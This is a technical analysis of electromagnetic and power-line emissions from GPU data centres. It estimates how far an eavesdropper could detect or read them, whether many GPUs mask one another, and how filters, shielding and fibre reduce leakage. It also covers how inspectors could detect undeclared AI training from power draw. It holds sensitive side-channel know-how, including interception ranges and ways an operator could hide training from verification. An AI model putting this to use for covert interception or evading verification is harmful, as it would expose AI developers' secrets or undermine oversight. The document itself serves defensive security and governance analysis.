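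The CHIME radio telescope, near Penticton in British Columbia, receives between 400 and 800 MHz. According to *An Overview of CHIME, the Canadian Hydrogen Intensity Mapping Experiment* (2022), mountains shield the site from nearby cities, but satellites, aircraft, wireless communication and television still contaminate a significant part of the band.

*Overview of the Canadian Hydrogen Observatory and Radio Transient Detector (CHORD) Project* (Bandura, Belostotski et al., 2026) describes a new telescope that covers 300 to 1,500 MHz. Hydrogen and helium in space emit at 115 known frequencies in that range, and the team expects to use about 70 of them after accounting for interference. A city has more transmitters, but the operator of a GPU hall can't assume that they cover every frequency.

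### Evidence from radio observatories

Observatories put computers near some of the most sensitive receivers in existence, so they have to limit the computers' emissions. The CHIME radio telescope processes its data on site with 256 computers, each containing four GPU chips. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (Denman, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes the two shipping containers that house them. Each container holds a commercially made Faraday cage, a closed metal enclosure that provides at least 110 dB of shielding from below 1 MHz to many gigahertz. Power enters through filters, and data lines enter through a brass plate half a metre square. Liquid carries away most of the heat.

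A rough calculation shows why astronomers might want so much shielding. Suppose one of these computers emitted at the Class A limit at 600 MHz, 100 m from an antenna with no gain in its direction. That distance is realistic for an observatory, since CHORD's dishes connect to their receiver huts through 125 m of cable. With CHIME's receiver noise of about 50 K, the computer's signal would be about 25 dB above the noise in a 120 kHz band. If all 256 computers emitted at that limit and their power added up, the total would be 49 dB above the noise. With 110 dB of shielding, it would be 61 dB below the noise.

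Astronomers need this much shielding because they average their data for a long time. Averaging for a day in a 120 kHz band can, in principle, reveal a steady signal 50 dB below the noise. The shielding would keep the computers' emissions about 11 dB below that level.

On the same assumptions, the signal from a single unshielded computer emitting at the legal limit would equal the receiver's own noise about 1.8 km away, with nothing in between. Real machines emit far less than the limit at most frequencies, and 110 dB is the cage's rating, not a measurement of GPU emissions. The calculation also covers only detection range.

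CHIME has also picked up an unintended emission from real equipment, a narrow line at 690 MHz. The team traced it to the local oscillator of a nearby telescope, a steady tone that a receiver generates for its own use. The line was visible in recordings that averaged the signal over a tenth of a second. Like any steady carrier, it reveals only that its source is running.

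## Whether thousands of GPUs hide one another

The noise considered so far comes from outside the hall or from the receiver. A hall with 10,000 GPUs also produces its own noise, because anyone trying to pick up one GPU also receives emissions from the other 9,999. How well this interference protects a secret depends on whether a listener can tell the GPUs apart and whether the GPUs work independently.

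### One machine among 10,000

GPUs in different servers usually run on separate clocks, so their powers add, as those of independent noise do. If each of N machines delivers a power p to the receiver, the signal-to-noise ratio for one of them is

SNR = p / [(N − 1)·p + n]

where n is the power of all other noise. Near the hall n hardly matters, and the ratio is 1/(N − 1). With 10,000 machines, each is 40 dB below the rest. With 100,000, the figure would be 50 dB.

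The received power p cancels out of that ratio, and so does distance. Signal and self-interference weaken at the same rate as a listener moves away, so distance matters only once the hall's total emissions fall to about the level of the outside noise. The table assumes free space and a machine whose signal alone would equal the outside noise at 10 m.

| Distance | SNR of one machine alone | SNR of the same machine among 10,000 | Loss caused by the others |
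|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −20 dB | −40 dB | 20 dB |
| 200 m | −26 dB | −40 dB | 14 dB |
| 500 m | −34 dB | −41 dB | 7 dB |
| 1 km | −40 dB | −43 dB | 3 dB |
| 2 km | −46 dB | −47 dB | 1 dB |

A site can't add the protection from self-interference to the protection from distance. At 500 m, distance alone puts the target machine's signal 34 dB below the noise, and interference from the other machines alone would put it 40 dB below, but together they give 41 dB of protection, not 74. Protection from shielding the whole hall can't simply be added to that from self-interference either, because the shielding weakens the other machines' signals as much as the target's.

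A listener can also average repeated recordings. If the other machines' emissions differ from one recording to the next, averaging 10,000 aligned repetitions makes up 40 dB. That number is modest if the signal is clear when the machine runs alone, but a signal that is already faint would need prohibitively many more. Horvath and colleagues needed 2 million traces for their partial results on single weights at 1 m. If most of the noise in that test came from other work on the same card, adding 9,999 similar cards would raise the number to about 20 billion.

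### The hall as a whole

The machines that hide one another also make the hall easier to detect. Ten thousand equal emitters produce 40 dB more power than one, which in free space multiplies the detection range by 100. In general

d_hall = d₁ · N^(1/n)

where d₁ is the detection range of one machine and n is now the path-loss exponent. In free space n is 2, so the range grows with the square root of N. Near the ground and beyond the breakpoint, where n is 4, 10,000 machines are detectable from only 10 times as far as one.

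In the earlier free-space calculation for the CHIME telescope, emissions from one unshielded computer at the legal limit would match the receiver's noise at 1.8 km, so those from all 256 would match it at 29 km. At that distance, hills and the curvature of the Earth usually block the path.

The law assumes a receiver whose band covers the signals from all the machines. A listener who only wants to know that some computer is running can look for a single clock's steady tone in a band 1 Hz wide. Most of the other clocks fall outside that band, so they add little to the range.

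Detecting a large hall by its radio emissions reveals little that satellites can't already see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, puts the power draw of about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators at 10 MW. It reports that satellites reliably find data centres above that size, mainly from their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Radio emissions could help detect smaller halls, or show how busy a hall is from hour to hour.

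If the machines work on unrelated jobs, a listener can learn little from their combined emissions beyond the average load. Suppose each machine's emission varies by 10% with its activity. These variations partly cancel, so the total from N machines varies by only 10%/√N, or 0.1% for 10,000 machines. The listener could tell that the hall gets busier in the morning, but not what any one customer was running.

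### Position and direction

The 40 dB figure is calculated as if all the machines were equally far from the listener, but a listener close to the hall is much nearer to some machines than to others. If the nearest rack is 10 m away and the middle of the hall is 60 m away, the signal from a machine in the nearest rack arrives about 15 dB stronger than the signal from one in the middle.

The listener doesn't gain the whole 15 dB, because other machines are almost as close as the nearest one. The next table gives the result for 10,000 machines spread evenly over a hall 100 m square, with the listener facing the middle of one side. It includes only free-space losses.

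| Distance to the nearest machine | Nearest machine against all the others | Nearest machine against the outer row only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −37 dB | −20 dB |
| 30 m | −33 dB | −18 dB |
| 10 m | −27 dB | −14 dB |

The last column describes a hall whose outer row of 100 machines blocks all signals from the machines behind it. Metal racks block much of the signal from the rows further in, so a real hall probably lies between the two columns. The metal shields the inner machines but also removes most of the interference that was hiding the outer ones, so for the machines nearest the wall, the 40 dB can shrink to 14 dB.

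A directional antenna can reduce the interference further. At a distance d, an antenna of width D picks up a strip of the hall roughly

w = λ·d/D

wide, where λ is the wavelength. At 2.5 GHz and 100 m, an antenna 1.3 m wide, the size Kuhn thought an eavesdropper could hide, receives a strip about 9 m wide. That strip runs through the full depth of the hall and widens towards the back. In the example above, it would exclude enough of the other machines to bring the nearest one from −37 dB to about −28 dB.

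Separating single racks is much harder. The antenna would have to be 20 m across to pick out one 60 cm wide rack from 100 m away. Voltage regulators emit at wavelengths of about a kilometre, so an antenna can't separate their signals by direction within the hall.

Research on hidden cameras shows that the direction of an unintended emission can be found. *SpyDir* (2026) describes a system that locates concealed devices from their clock emissions, whereas earlier detectors could only reveal that the devices were present. Finding one device in a room is easier than separating thousands of similar ones. Direction finding can also fail if most of the signal escapes the building through one air intake, because every machine behind the metal cladding then appears to be in the same direction.

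Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs that share a large model. The idea depends on each antenna receiving a different mixture. *ClawGuard* (2026), a study that monitors AI agents through their computer's emissions, describes such a mixture for the parts of a single machine. Applied to a hall, it would be

X(t) = Σ H_j · E_j(t) + noise

where E_j is the emission of source j and H_j is the effect of the path from that source to the antenna. In the simplest case, K antennas provide K equations, enough to separate K sources if all the paths are known. Eight antennas might separate the eight GPUs of one server on a test bench. In a hall they would leave more than 9,990 sources unaccounted for, and the paths would change whenever someone opened a rack door.

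### Differences between clocks

No two clocks run at exactly the same frequency. Electronic equipment usually takes its timing from quartz crystals, which may be off by tens of parts per million. With a tolerance of 25 parts per million either way, clocks with a nominal frequency of 1 GHz spread over a range of 50 kHz. Zhan and colleagues could distinguish two similar cards by such a difference.

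With 10,000 clocks in the same 50 kHz band, the average gap between their tones is 5 Hz. Activity that repeats f times a second produces sidebands f hertz either side of its clock's tone, so the sidebands of anything faster than a few cycles a second overlap with the signals of neighbouring clocks. In principle, a listener could follow each machine separately and see when it starts and stops a job, but could not watch it go through the layers of a model.

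For faster patterns, the differences in clock frequency still reduce the interference. A pattern of 100 changes a second, roughly the pace of the layers that Xiao and colleagues recorded on consumer cards, takes up about 200 Hz. About 40 of the 10,000 clocks fall in that band, so one machine is 16 dB below the others, rather than the 40 dB it would be if all the clocks shared the band. If a data-centre accelerator finishes a layer in a fifth of a millisecond, the pattern takes up about 10 kHz, some 2,000 other clocks fall in the same band, and the machine is 33 dB below them. These figures somewhat underestimate the interference, because sharp changes in activity also spread weakly over a much wider band.

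Drift also makes the slow patterns harder to follow. A gap of 5 Hz at 1 GHz is five parts in a billion. Kuhn observes that the crystals in graphics cards drift out of the tolerance needed for long display averaging within a few seconds. That tolerance is stricter than five parts in a billion, but temperature changes in a busy hall could easily move a clock's frequency past those of many similar clocks over an hour. The listener would then have to keep working out which tone belonged to which machine. GPUs that share a timing reference, as some in the same server may, have no difference in frequency to exploit.

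Other features also distinguish machines. In *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), van Eck considered whether an office could protect its terminals by putting many of them in one room. Experiments showed that this was "not a real solution". Each terminal radiated most strongly at certain resonances, which differed even between two units of the same type, so an eavesdropper could tune to a frequency where one terminal dominated. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks and Discussion on their Case-Progressing Potential* (2019) cites later work in which counterfeit hardware could be distinguished by its emissions from genuine hardware of the same design.

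Van Eck's result is the only experimental evidence here against the idea that many machines mask one another's emissions, and it doesn't scale directly to a GPU hall. If each machine had one dominant resonance 10 MHz wide, somewhere within a range of 1 GHz, about 100 resonances would fit without overlap, which is more than enough for a room of 20 terminals. With 10,000 machines, about 100 would share each 10 MHz band, and the signal from any one of them would still be 20 dB below the combined signal of the others.

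The ways of separating machines also reinforce one another. If a listener can receive only the outer row of 100 machines, the received clocks are about 500 Hz apart on average, so a pattern 200 Hz wide often has no other clock in its band. Self-interference may therefore give no protection to a slow enough pattern from a machine in that row.

### When the machines work in step

A large training run breaks the assumption that the machines work independently. Usually, many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model, called a replica, and process different parts of the training data. At the end of each step, the replicas combine their results and update their weights, and the next step starts only when this exchange has finished. Thousands of machines therefore compute and wait at the same times, and this cycle also appears in the hall's power supply.

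Let s(t) be the rhythm that all the machines share, u_i(t) the part of the activity that is peculiar to machine i, and m the fraction by which each of them changes the emission. The total received power is then

P(t) = N·p·[1 + m·s(t)] + m·p·Σ u_i(t)

The shared part grows in proportion to N, but the sum of the individual parts grows only with √N. If m is 10%, the hall's total emission varies by 10% with the shared rhythm and by 0.1% with everything else, so a distant receiver picks up a signal from a hall in training that varies much like that of a single, far stronger GPU.

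The clocks are still not locked together, so their tones drift in and out of phase and the total signal flickers even when the activity is constant. Averaged over a time T and a bandwidth B, the flicker is about 1/√(B·T) of the total. For clocks spread over 50 kHz, that is 14% within a millisecond but only 1.4% within a tenth of a second. A 10% change that lasts a tenth of a second would stand out in a single recording. If it lasted only a millisecond, it would need averaging over many training steps, and a long run provides hundreds of thousands.

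This matters most for a model's architecture. Xiao and colleagues recovered architectures from single cards up to 6 m away. If 10,000 such cards ran the same layers at the same moment, the combined signal would be 40 dB stronger, and the free-space range would grow to 600 m. This is an upper limit, because flicker, walls and racks would all reduce the range, and real replicas aren't perfectly synchronized.

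Adding signals from machines that are slightly out of step blurs them in the same way as misaligned recordings, so the formula in the section on range estimates applies here too. If the replicas' timing varies by a millisecond, a pattern that repeats 100 times a second loses less than 2 dB, but one that repeats 500 times a second loses 43 dB. The alternation between computing and exchanging data would survive, as would layers that take tens of milliseconds, but anything much shorter would be averaged out.

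Large models are also too big for one GPU, so developers divide each replica among many, and how they divide it affects the signal. Some split every layer across the GPUs of a server, which then work on the same layer at once and keep a shared rhythm. Others give each GPU a different set of layers and pass the data along, as on an assembly line. Some GPUs then work on early layers while others work on late ones, which makes the hall's total signal smoother. Xiao and colleagues point out that this second method gives each GPU a distinct signal, so a listener would have to separate the GPUs' signals before reconstructing the model. Large training runs often combine several methods, and there is no public evidence on what the resulting signal looks like from outside.

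Replicas could in theory help a listener who wants the weights. Suppose each replica uses 100 GPUs, so a hall of 10,000 holds 100 copies of every weight. At each moment, 100 GPUs may be multiplying the same weight by different inputs. If the listener knew all 100 inputs, the predictable part of the emission would have 100 times the power of one GPU's, putting it 20 dB below the rest of the hall instead of 40 dB.

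Horvath and colleagues show the same effect inside a single chip. They write that parallel computation generally adds noise and makes attacks harder, by an amount that depends on the hardware and the measurement. But the chip they attacked multiplied each weight by 16 inputs at once. By predicting the combined emission of those 16 multiplications, they needed far fewer traces than earlier work that modelled one thread at a time and treated the rest as noise.

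Across a hall, the attacker would need to know what all 100 replicas were processing at each instant, which is much harder than knowing this for one chip. Without that knowledge, the replicas' emissions only add noise.

Emissions from the other machines are most effective at hiding data that only one machine is processing. In a training hall, this is each replica's batch of text. In a hall that serves customers, it is their prompts and the answers. The machines' shared rhythm makes this data harder to intercept because it acts as repeating noise, which an eavesdropper can't remove by averaging.

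A hall that serves customers is closer to the independent case. Many of its servers may run the same model, but requests reach them at different times and have different lengths, so the servers don't process the same layers in step. The pattern that would reveal the architecture largely cancels in the combined signal, so a listener would have to isolate one server or one group of GPUs to see it.

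### The case for masking

Using many machines to hide one another's emissions is an old idea that TEMPEST specialists call masking. According to *TEMPEST*, Bell Laboratories proposed it alongside shielding and filtering when it studied its leaking encryption device during the Second World War. Masking was meant mostly for signals that travel through the air. The 1951 rule that accepted ten teletypewriters running at once relied on it. If the ten machines' signals were equally strong and independent, each was 9.5 dB below the combined signal of the other nine.

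The argument has returned with cloud computing. Jaikaran and Benson (2026) list masking among four ways the US government has dealt with compromising emanations in *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum to Senator Ron Wyden. They write that cloud computing has brought several of these protections as a side benefit, because many machines run at once and data centres are distant and physically hardened. For an individual customer's data, the 40 dB calculation supports their claim. But they give no measurements, and they rely on unclassified and declassified documents because much about the subject remains secret.

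Xiao and colleagues also suggest masking the real neural network's emissions by running dummy networks on the same GPU, and cite earlier work in which this reduced the leak. They warn that it can greatly slow the real model, which costs a company money. They prefer it to jamming in one respect, because noise strong enough to cover the GPU's emissions between 5 and 6 GHz could also disrupt Wi-Fi.

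Dummy workloads can hide a real network running on the same GPU, but this is weak evidence that separate GPUs in a busy hall hide one another. A dummy network shares the real network's position, direction and clock, so a listener can't use any of these to separate them, whereas a neighbouring GPU differs in all three.

### Why a site should not rely on it

Nobody appears to have published measurements of emissions from a multi-GPU server, or a rack of them, that would test whether the GPUs mask one another. The case for masking rests on calculation and on experience with older machines. As a simple first test, a laboratory could record one GPU in an eight-GPU server while switching the other seven on one at a time. If the GPUs' emissions are equally strong and independent, and a listener can't separate them, the interference should rise by 3 dB each time the number of other active GPUs doubles.

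The older evidence gives little reason for confidence in masking. In a volume of lectures from the early 1970s, the NSA listed the main countermeasures in use at the time as low-level keying (signalling with small voltages), shielding, filtering, grounding, isolation and physical protection. Masking was not on the list, although it had been official policy 20 years earlier. Jaikaran and Benson likewise name distancing, shielding and filtering as the measures that the government builds into its secure rooms. Neither source explains why masking is missing, so the omission doesn't show that it failed. One likely reason is that masking, unlike a wall, has no guaranteed minimum effect, because it depends on what the other machines are doing at the time.

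If nine-tenths of a 10,000-GPU hall falls idle, the remaining machines lose 10 dB of cover. If only one eight-GPU server is still working, each of its GPUs is hidden by seven others, which provide at most 8.5 dB. Idle machines still emit steady tones and memory-refresh signals, but these interfere less with a working GPU's pattern. Halls are lightly loaded when they open, during maintenance and between training runs, and an eavesdropper who records for months can wait for such a period. An operator could run dummy work during these periods, but a full hall drawing 10 MW would use 240 MWh a day.

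Unusual machines are even less hidden. A hall may have 10,000 GPUs but only four servers that store cryptographic keys. If the processors in those servers emit at frequencies where the GPUs are quiet, N is 4, not 10,000, and each server is at most 5 dB below the other three combined. The GPUs still cause some interference at all frequencies because, as Kuhn notes, nearby computers also emit broadband impulses. The site would have to measure how much of it falls on the key servers' frequencies. Putting those servers in the middle of the hall, behind rows of metal racks, is more dependable than relying on the noise around them.

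The way the machines are connected can also undermine the calculation. By about 1962 the NSA had recognised that it couldn't judge an installation by testing one machine at a time, because wiring, grounding and the distance between machines often determined whether the whole was safe. It had the US Army build and test a complete prototype of one large communications system, and the Army corrected the weaknesses that the test revealed. In a GPU hall, thousands of machines share cables, metalwork and earth connections. Their combined emission may not be 10,000 times that of one, and one machine's signal may leave through a conductor that few others use.

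A range estimate should therefore treat the other machines differently for each secret. If the secret is whether the hall is busy, or what architecture it is training in step, their power adds to the signal, and 10,000 GPUs can raise the margin by as much as 40 dB. For the prompts, weights or keys in a single machine, a cautious estimate should start with no allowance for masking. A site could add one later if it has measured the interference at its perimeter, at the relevant frequencies, with the hall at its quietest.

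## Signals that leave along cables, pipes and earth connections

A radio wave loses most of its strength by spreading over a larger area as it travels. A cable instead guides a signal's energy along the line, so the loss depends on the line's length, where it branches and the signal's frequency. Conducted emissions therefore need a separate range estimate.

### The range equation for a conductor

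Kuhn gives a second version of his signal-to-noise formula for this case:

S/N = (U · G_p) / (a_c · U_n · f_r)

Here U is the signal's voltage where it leaves the equipment, U_n is the noise voltage at the receiver, and a_c is the total loss along the conductors between them. The processing gain G_p and the receiver's noise factor f_r are the same as before. There is no antenna gain. In decibels, the margin is

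M = U + G_p − U_n − f_r − SNR_min

and an eavesdropper can recover the secret wherever a_c is smaller than M.

A uniform cable loses a fixed number of decibels per metre at a given frequency, so each extra decibel of margin adds the same distance to the range. Suppose a cable loses 10 dB per kilometre at the frequency of interest. A signal with 30 dB of margin can then be intercepted up to 3 km away, and another 20 dB of processing gain extends this to 5 km. In free space, the same 20 dB would extend the range from 3 km to 30 km. Cables lose less at low frequencies, so slowly varying signals travel farthest.

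A power line that splits into four equal branches delivers at most a quarter of the signal's power to each, a loss of 6 dB, and reflections from junctions and open ends cancel the signal at some frequencies. Kuhn cites measurements between 1 and 60 MHz in three suburban homes and an apartment in New York. The average loss between two outlets was about 10 dB on the same circuit and 40 dB on different circuits, but the loss could vary with frequency by as much as 60 dB. An eavesdropper can choose a favourable frequency, so a cautious estimate should use the low end of the range of losses. Nobody seems to have published similar measurements for a GPU hall.

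With no appliances running nearby, the noise on power lines was about 40 dB above a receiver's thermal noise up to 20 MHz, and 25 to 30 dB above it from 20 to 60 MHz. A security estimate needs figures for the quietest conditions, but Kuhn warns that the study's statistics describe the noisiest, because it was meant to help designers of power-line communication.

For a computer display, Kuhn assumed noise of 40 dBµV in a 50 MHz band, a line loss of 10 dB, a receiver noise factor of 10 dB and a processing gain of 15 dB. The signal on the mains cable must then stay below 45 dBµV, or about 0.2 millivolts. He concluded that the Class B limits for mains cables would have to be about 57 dB stricter, and that a shielded room needs 70 dB of filtering on its cables. He seems to have converted the limits from a 120 kHz band, although the standard measures voltages on cables in a 9 kHz band. Using 9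 kHz in the same calculation would raise the 57 dB figure to about 80 dB, so 70 dB of filtering might not be enough for equipment that emits at the legal limit.

### From the GPU to the utility

Racks usually take in alternating current at 415 or 480 volts, according to Flex, a maker of power equipment. A busbar, a thick metal conductor, distributes the converted current to the servers. The table follows a signal outward from the chip, though the order of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the transformers varies between sites.

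| Stage | Passes | Weakens | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator beside the GPU | Load changes up to tens of kilohertz | Faster changes | Tones at hundreds of kilohertz |
| Busbar | Nearly everything, within the rack | The highest frequencies | Little |
| Rack power supply | Load changes that take about 50 milliseconds or longer | Faster changes, and its own noise above 150 kHz | Ripple at 50 to 150 kHz |
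| UPS that converts all the power twice | Slow load changes | Ripple and higher frequencies | Its own switching noise |
| Transformer | Slow load changes | Ripple and higher frequencies | Little |

Close to the chip, the supply current can reveal what kind of work a GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in the supply cable of a single H200, a data-centre GPU, while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models missing from its training data. The method does not identify the model's weights. Most of the information about AI work was at frequencies below 20 kHz.

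The rack's power supply removes most of this detail. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews 160 documents on how data centres behave as grid loads. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but its supply holds the input current for one or two mains cycles, so the facility's load takes about 50 milliseconds to change.

The supply also puts its own signal on the mains. One of its stages switches 50,000 to 150,000 times a second to make the input current follow the mains voltage. Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues (2023) showed in *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI* that a server's power use can be estimated from the resulting ripple. In a five-day test, they estimated the consumption of each of ten servers from a single measurement point, with an average error below 7%. They could tell the supplies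 apart because small manufacturing differences gave each one its own frequency, between 65 and 70 kHz. They expect this to become harder with many more servers on one circuit.

Interference rules do little to reduce this ripple. US limits on conducted emissions start at 150 or 450 kHz, according to *PowerHammer* (2018), a study of malicious software that deliberately signals over power lines. Manufacturers design power-supply filters to meet such limits, so the ripple falls just below the filtered range.

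In the experiment by Sen Gupta and colleagues, the ripple gave one power reading per server per second, which is too slow to show a model's layers but could show which machines are busy. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, used the same kind of ripple to estimate the total load of other tenants in a shared data centre, and their estimates closely tracked the real load. If an AI developer rents part of a building, another tenant on the same power circuit may therefore be able to eavesdrop on it from inside the site's fence.

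Sen Gupta and colleagues treat each transformer as a boundary between separate networks for the ripple, because transformers block high frequencies. They don't give the attenuation in decibels, and some energy can cross through the capacitance between the windings. A UPS helps only while it continuously converts all the power, which Cheerla distinguishes from an energy-saving mode that bypasses the conversion. A site that measured its leakage in one mode would have to measure it again in the other.

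### Power swings from synchronised training

Slow changes in load, including the power swings of GPUs that train in step, pass through every stage because the hall has to draw the power it uses from somewhere. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports measurements from a large training job. It puts the swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs, with most of the energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

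A single H100 can cut its power draw by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a swing of 667 watts per GPU at the grid connection, including power-supply losses. That gives 6.7 MW for 10,000 GPUs and 66.7 MW for 100,000. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes the same synchronised step appearing at the distribution units, the substation and the grid connection.

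Cheerla describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that contained a regular cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first took it for a grid stability problem and later traced it to data-centre workloads. Dominion also recorded a 14.7 Hz oscillation that lasted about two hours, but this came from the input stage of a data centre's uninterruptible power supplies. An oscillation on the power line is therefore weak evidence of a particular workload unless its source is known.

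The power draw may also carry finer detail. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the busy part of each cycle, and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) mentions variations shorter than a millisecond. The rack power supplies should remove the sub-millisecond variations and weaken the fluctuations near 30 Hz.

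The distance at which someone can detect the swings depends on the grid. NVIDIA acknowledges that sudden load changes can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers. A rough upper estimate of the relative voltage change at the connection is the power swing divided by the grid's short-circuit power there, which is a measure of the grid's strength. For a swing of 6.7 MW and an illustrative short-circuit power of 5,000 MVA, that is about 0.13%. Mains voltage can drift by several per cent over a day, but a listener could separate a regular swing from slow drift by averaging over many steps. No one seems to know how far from a hall this would work.

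### What the swings could reveal

A power meter at the site's edge could show whether a hall is being used to train AI. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method for inspectors to detect undeclared training without trusting the operator. It detects the regular rhythm of a training run's power draw and tracks it as it drifts. On simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, taken only twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

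Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways for an operator to hide. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, hiding up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the method still detected at least 87% of these runs over a whole day. In small-scale training tests, varying the work this much also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%. Real facilities may be harder to read than the simulation, which assumed that the power equipment passes the signal unchanged.

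The length of a step reveals something about the model too. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

n · s · T ≈ 6 · P · B

where n is the number of GPUs, s the operations each performs per second, T the computing time per step, P the number of parameters and B the number of tokens in a step. Suppose an outsider works out that 10,000 GPUs each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 2.5 seconds. The model could then have 400 billion parameters and process 4 million tokens per step, or have 100 billion and process 17 million. The outsider learns the product of the two numbers but neither one separately.

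The power swings could also show when a run starts, stops or restarts after a failure. They are very unlikely to reveal weights, because the meter adds up the power of every GPU, and each GPU performs trillions of operations in the 50 milliseconds over which the power supplies smooth the load. Most layers also run too briefly to stand out, so this kind of measurement reveals little about the architecture.

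### Smoothing the load

Operators have their own reason to reduce the swings, which can damage generators. Choukse and colleagues compare three methods: extra calculations that keep the GPUs busy during pauses, a minimum power level built into the GPU, and energy storage in the rack. In a simulation with the minimum set at 90% of the GPU's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software smoothing completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's load.

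Smoothing that satisfies a utility may still leave a readable signal. Southern Company, a US utility, allows swings of up to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. The main rhythm of a 10,000-GPU hall has an amplitude of only about 2.5 MW by the estimate above, so the hall could meet this limit without smoothing. The GPU feature that Choukse and colleagues tested still permits swings of about 20% of rated power. That is 12 dB less than a swing of 80%, and a listener could compensate for the reduction by averaging 16 times as many steps, if the steps line up.

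Storage can do better, and hiding the steps takes little energy. If 10,000 GPUs compute for 2 seconds and pause for half a second, a battery or capacitor needs to store only about 0.7 kWh to level their load, although it must charge at more than 5 MW. Disguising an idle hour would take 6.7 MWh. The EasyRider prototype, which combines capacitors, inductors and batteries, turned an abrupt drop in a rack's power into a change over tens of seconds. A site can therefore realistically hide its step timing from the grid, but hiding whether it is busy takes much more storage. The utility will know the average load anyway because it bills for the energy.

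### Data cables, pipes and earth

A wire can carry a machine's emissions without being connected to it. A changing current induces a voltage in any conductor that runs alongside it, and the voltage increases with the current's frequency and the length of the parallel run. Security engineers call equipment and cables red if they handle unencrypted secrets and black if they don't. A black cable that passes close to red equipment can pick up a secret and carry it out of the building.

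Encrypting the traffic on a cable doesn't stop other signals from leaking along it. Kuhn retells an account by Peter Wright, a former scientist at MI5, Britain's security service. In 1960 British intelligence failed to break France's diplomatic cipher, so its scientists tapped the telex cable from the French embassy in London. Alongside the encrypted messages they found a faint second signal, the plain text, which had leaked through the cipher machine onto the line. In an AI hall, the copper cables that leave servers holding keys should be suspected of leaking in the same way, even if all the traffic sent over them is encrypted.

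Earth connections have leaked information for even longer. In the First World War, Allied field telephones used a single wire and returned the current through the ground. German troops listened in by driving spikes into the soil. The Allies responded by moving their earth connections hundreds and later thousands of metres behind the front, and by using twisted pairs of wires. A GPU hall needs a safety earth, and Sen Gupta and colleagues also found the power-supply ripple between the neutral and earth wires. But the hall can keep its connection to the ground well inside the controlled area.

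Liquid cooling adds metal pipes that may run from the racks to equipment outdoors. The NSA's account of signals on water pipes suggests that these pipes need attention, but there seem to be no published measurements of GPU emissions on them. A section of plastic pipe breaks the metal path, although the coolant inside may still conduct a little.

### Filters and fibre

A power-line filter passes the mains frequency and blocks higher ones. *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023) gives two industry benchmarks, 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz for mains supplies and 60 dB from 100 kHz to 1 GHz for individual pieces of equipment. The second range starts above the ripple at 65 to 70 kHz, so operators concerned about neighbours on the same circuit should check the frequency at which a filter's rating begins.

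The filters for a GPU hall would be large. Currie's company makes them for up to 4,800 amperes, and a 10 MW hall on a 415-volt three-phase supply draws about 14,000 amperes per phase. Filters also waste some power, leak current to earth and take up space. How they are installed matters as much as their rating, because a signal can radiate from the cable on one side of the filter to the cable on the other. Mounting the filter in the wall of a shielded room prevents this.

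Such filters can't remove the training swings, which are changes in the mains current itself. Filters also can't protect a fast data line, because the wanted signal uses the same high frequencies as the leak. Optical fibre avoids the problem if the cable has no metal armour or strengthening wires crossing the boundary. Telephone, alarm and building-control lines are easier to forget, and often still use copper.

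### Separation distances

The *TEMPEST* item on cables in the US Department of Defense's Traditional Security Checklist of December 2025 requires at least 5 cm between a red cable and a black one that leaves the inspectable space. The minimum rises to 15 cm if the two run in parallel for more than 30 m. No minimum applies if there is a metal conduit or enclosed metal tray between them.

The larger distance makes physical sense because the magnetic field of a red cable falls roughly with the square of the distance if the current flows out and back in adjacent wires. Tripling the distance then cuts the voltage induced per metre to about a ninth, which offsets a parallel run nine times as long.

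The matching *TEMPEST* item for equipment requires 30 cm between red machines and black lines that leave the inspectable space. The distance is 1 m for lines or equipment connected to radio transmitters. In both cases, the government's certified specialist can require more.

The checklist's inspectable space is similar to the controlled distance used in this field. It includes any area where the site has and exercises the legal authority to find and remove eavesdropping devices, and any area where officials consider eavesdropping impractical. The second part depends on a judgement about range, so a site that adopts the definition still needs to estimate that range.

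These rules are awkward to apply to a GPU rack because dozens of cables may pass within 30 cm of a server, and the server's own power cord can't be kept away from it. The simplest arrangement is to treat every cable in the rack as red and to place the filters and the change to fibre at the edge of the hall.

### Whether cables are the greater threat

Currie calls pick-up by outgoing cables the "more critical threat" and writes that someone could read a computer's ones and zeros from its mains cable several miles away. He gives no measurements, and he is a director of MPE, which sells the filters he recommends. The NSA's figures of a mile or more for conducted signals support him on distance, but they describe equipment from the 1970s or earlier. A teletypewriter handled only a few characters a second, slowly enough for their timing to remain detectable on a power line. A modern rack's power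 supply smooths out even changes that are a million times slower than a processor's individual operations.

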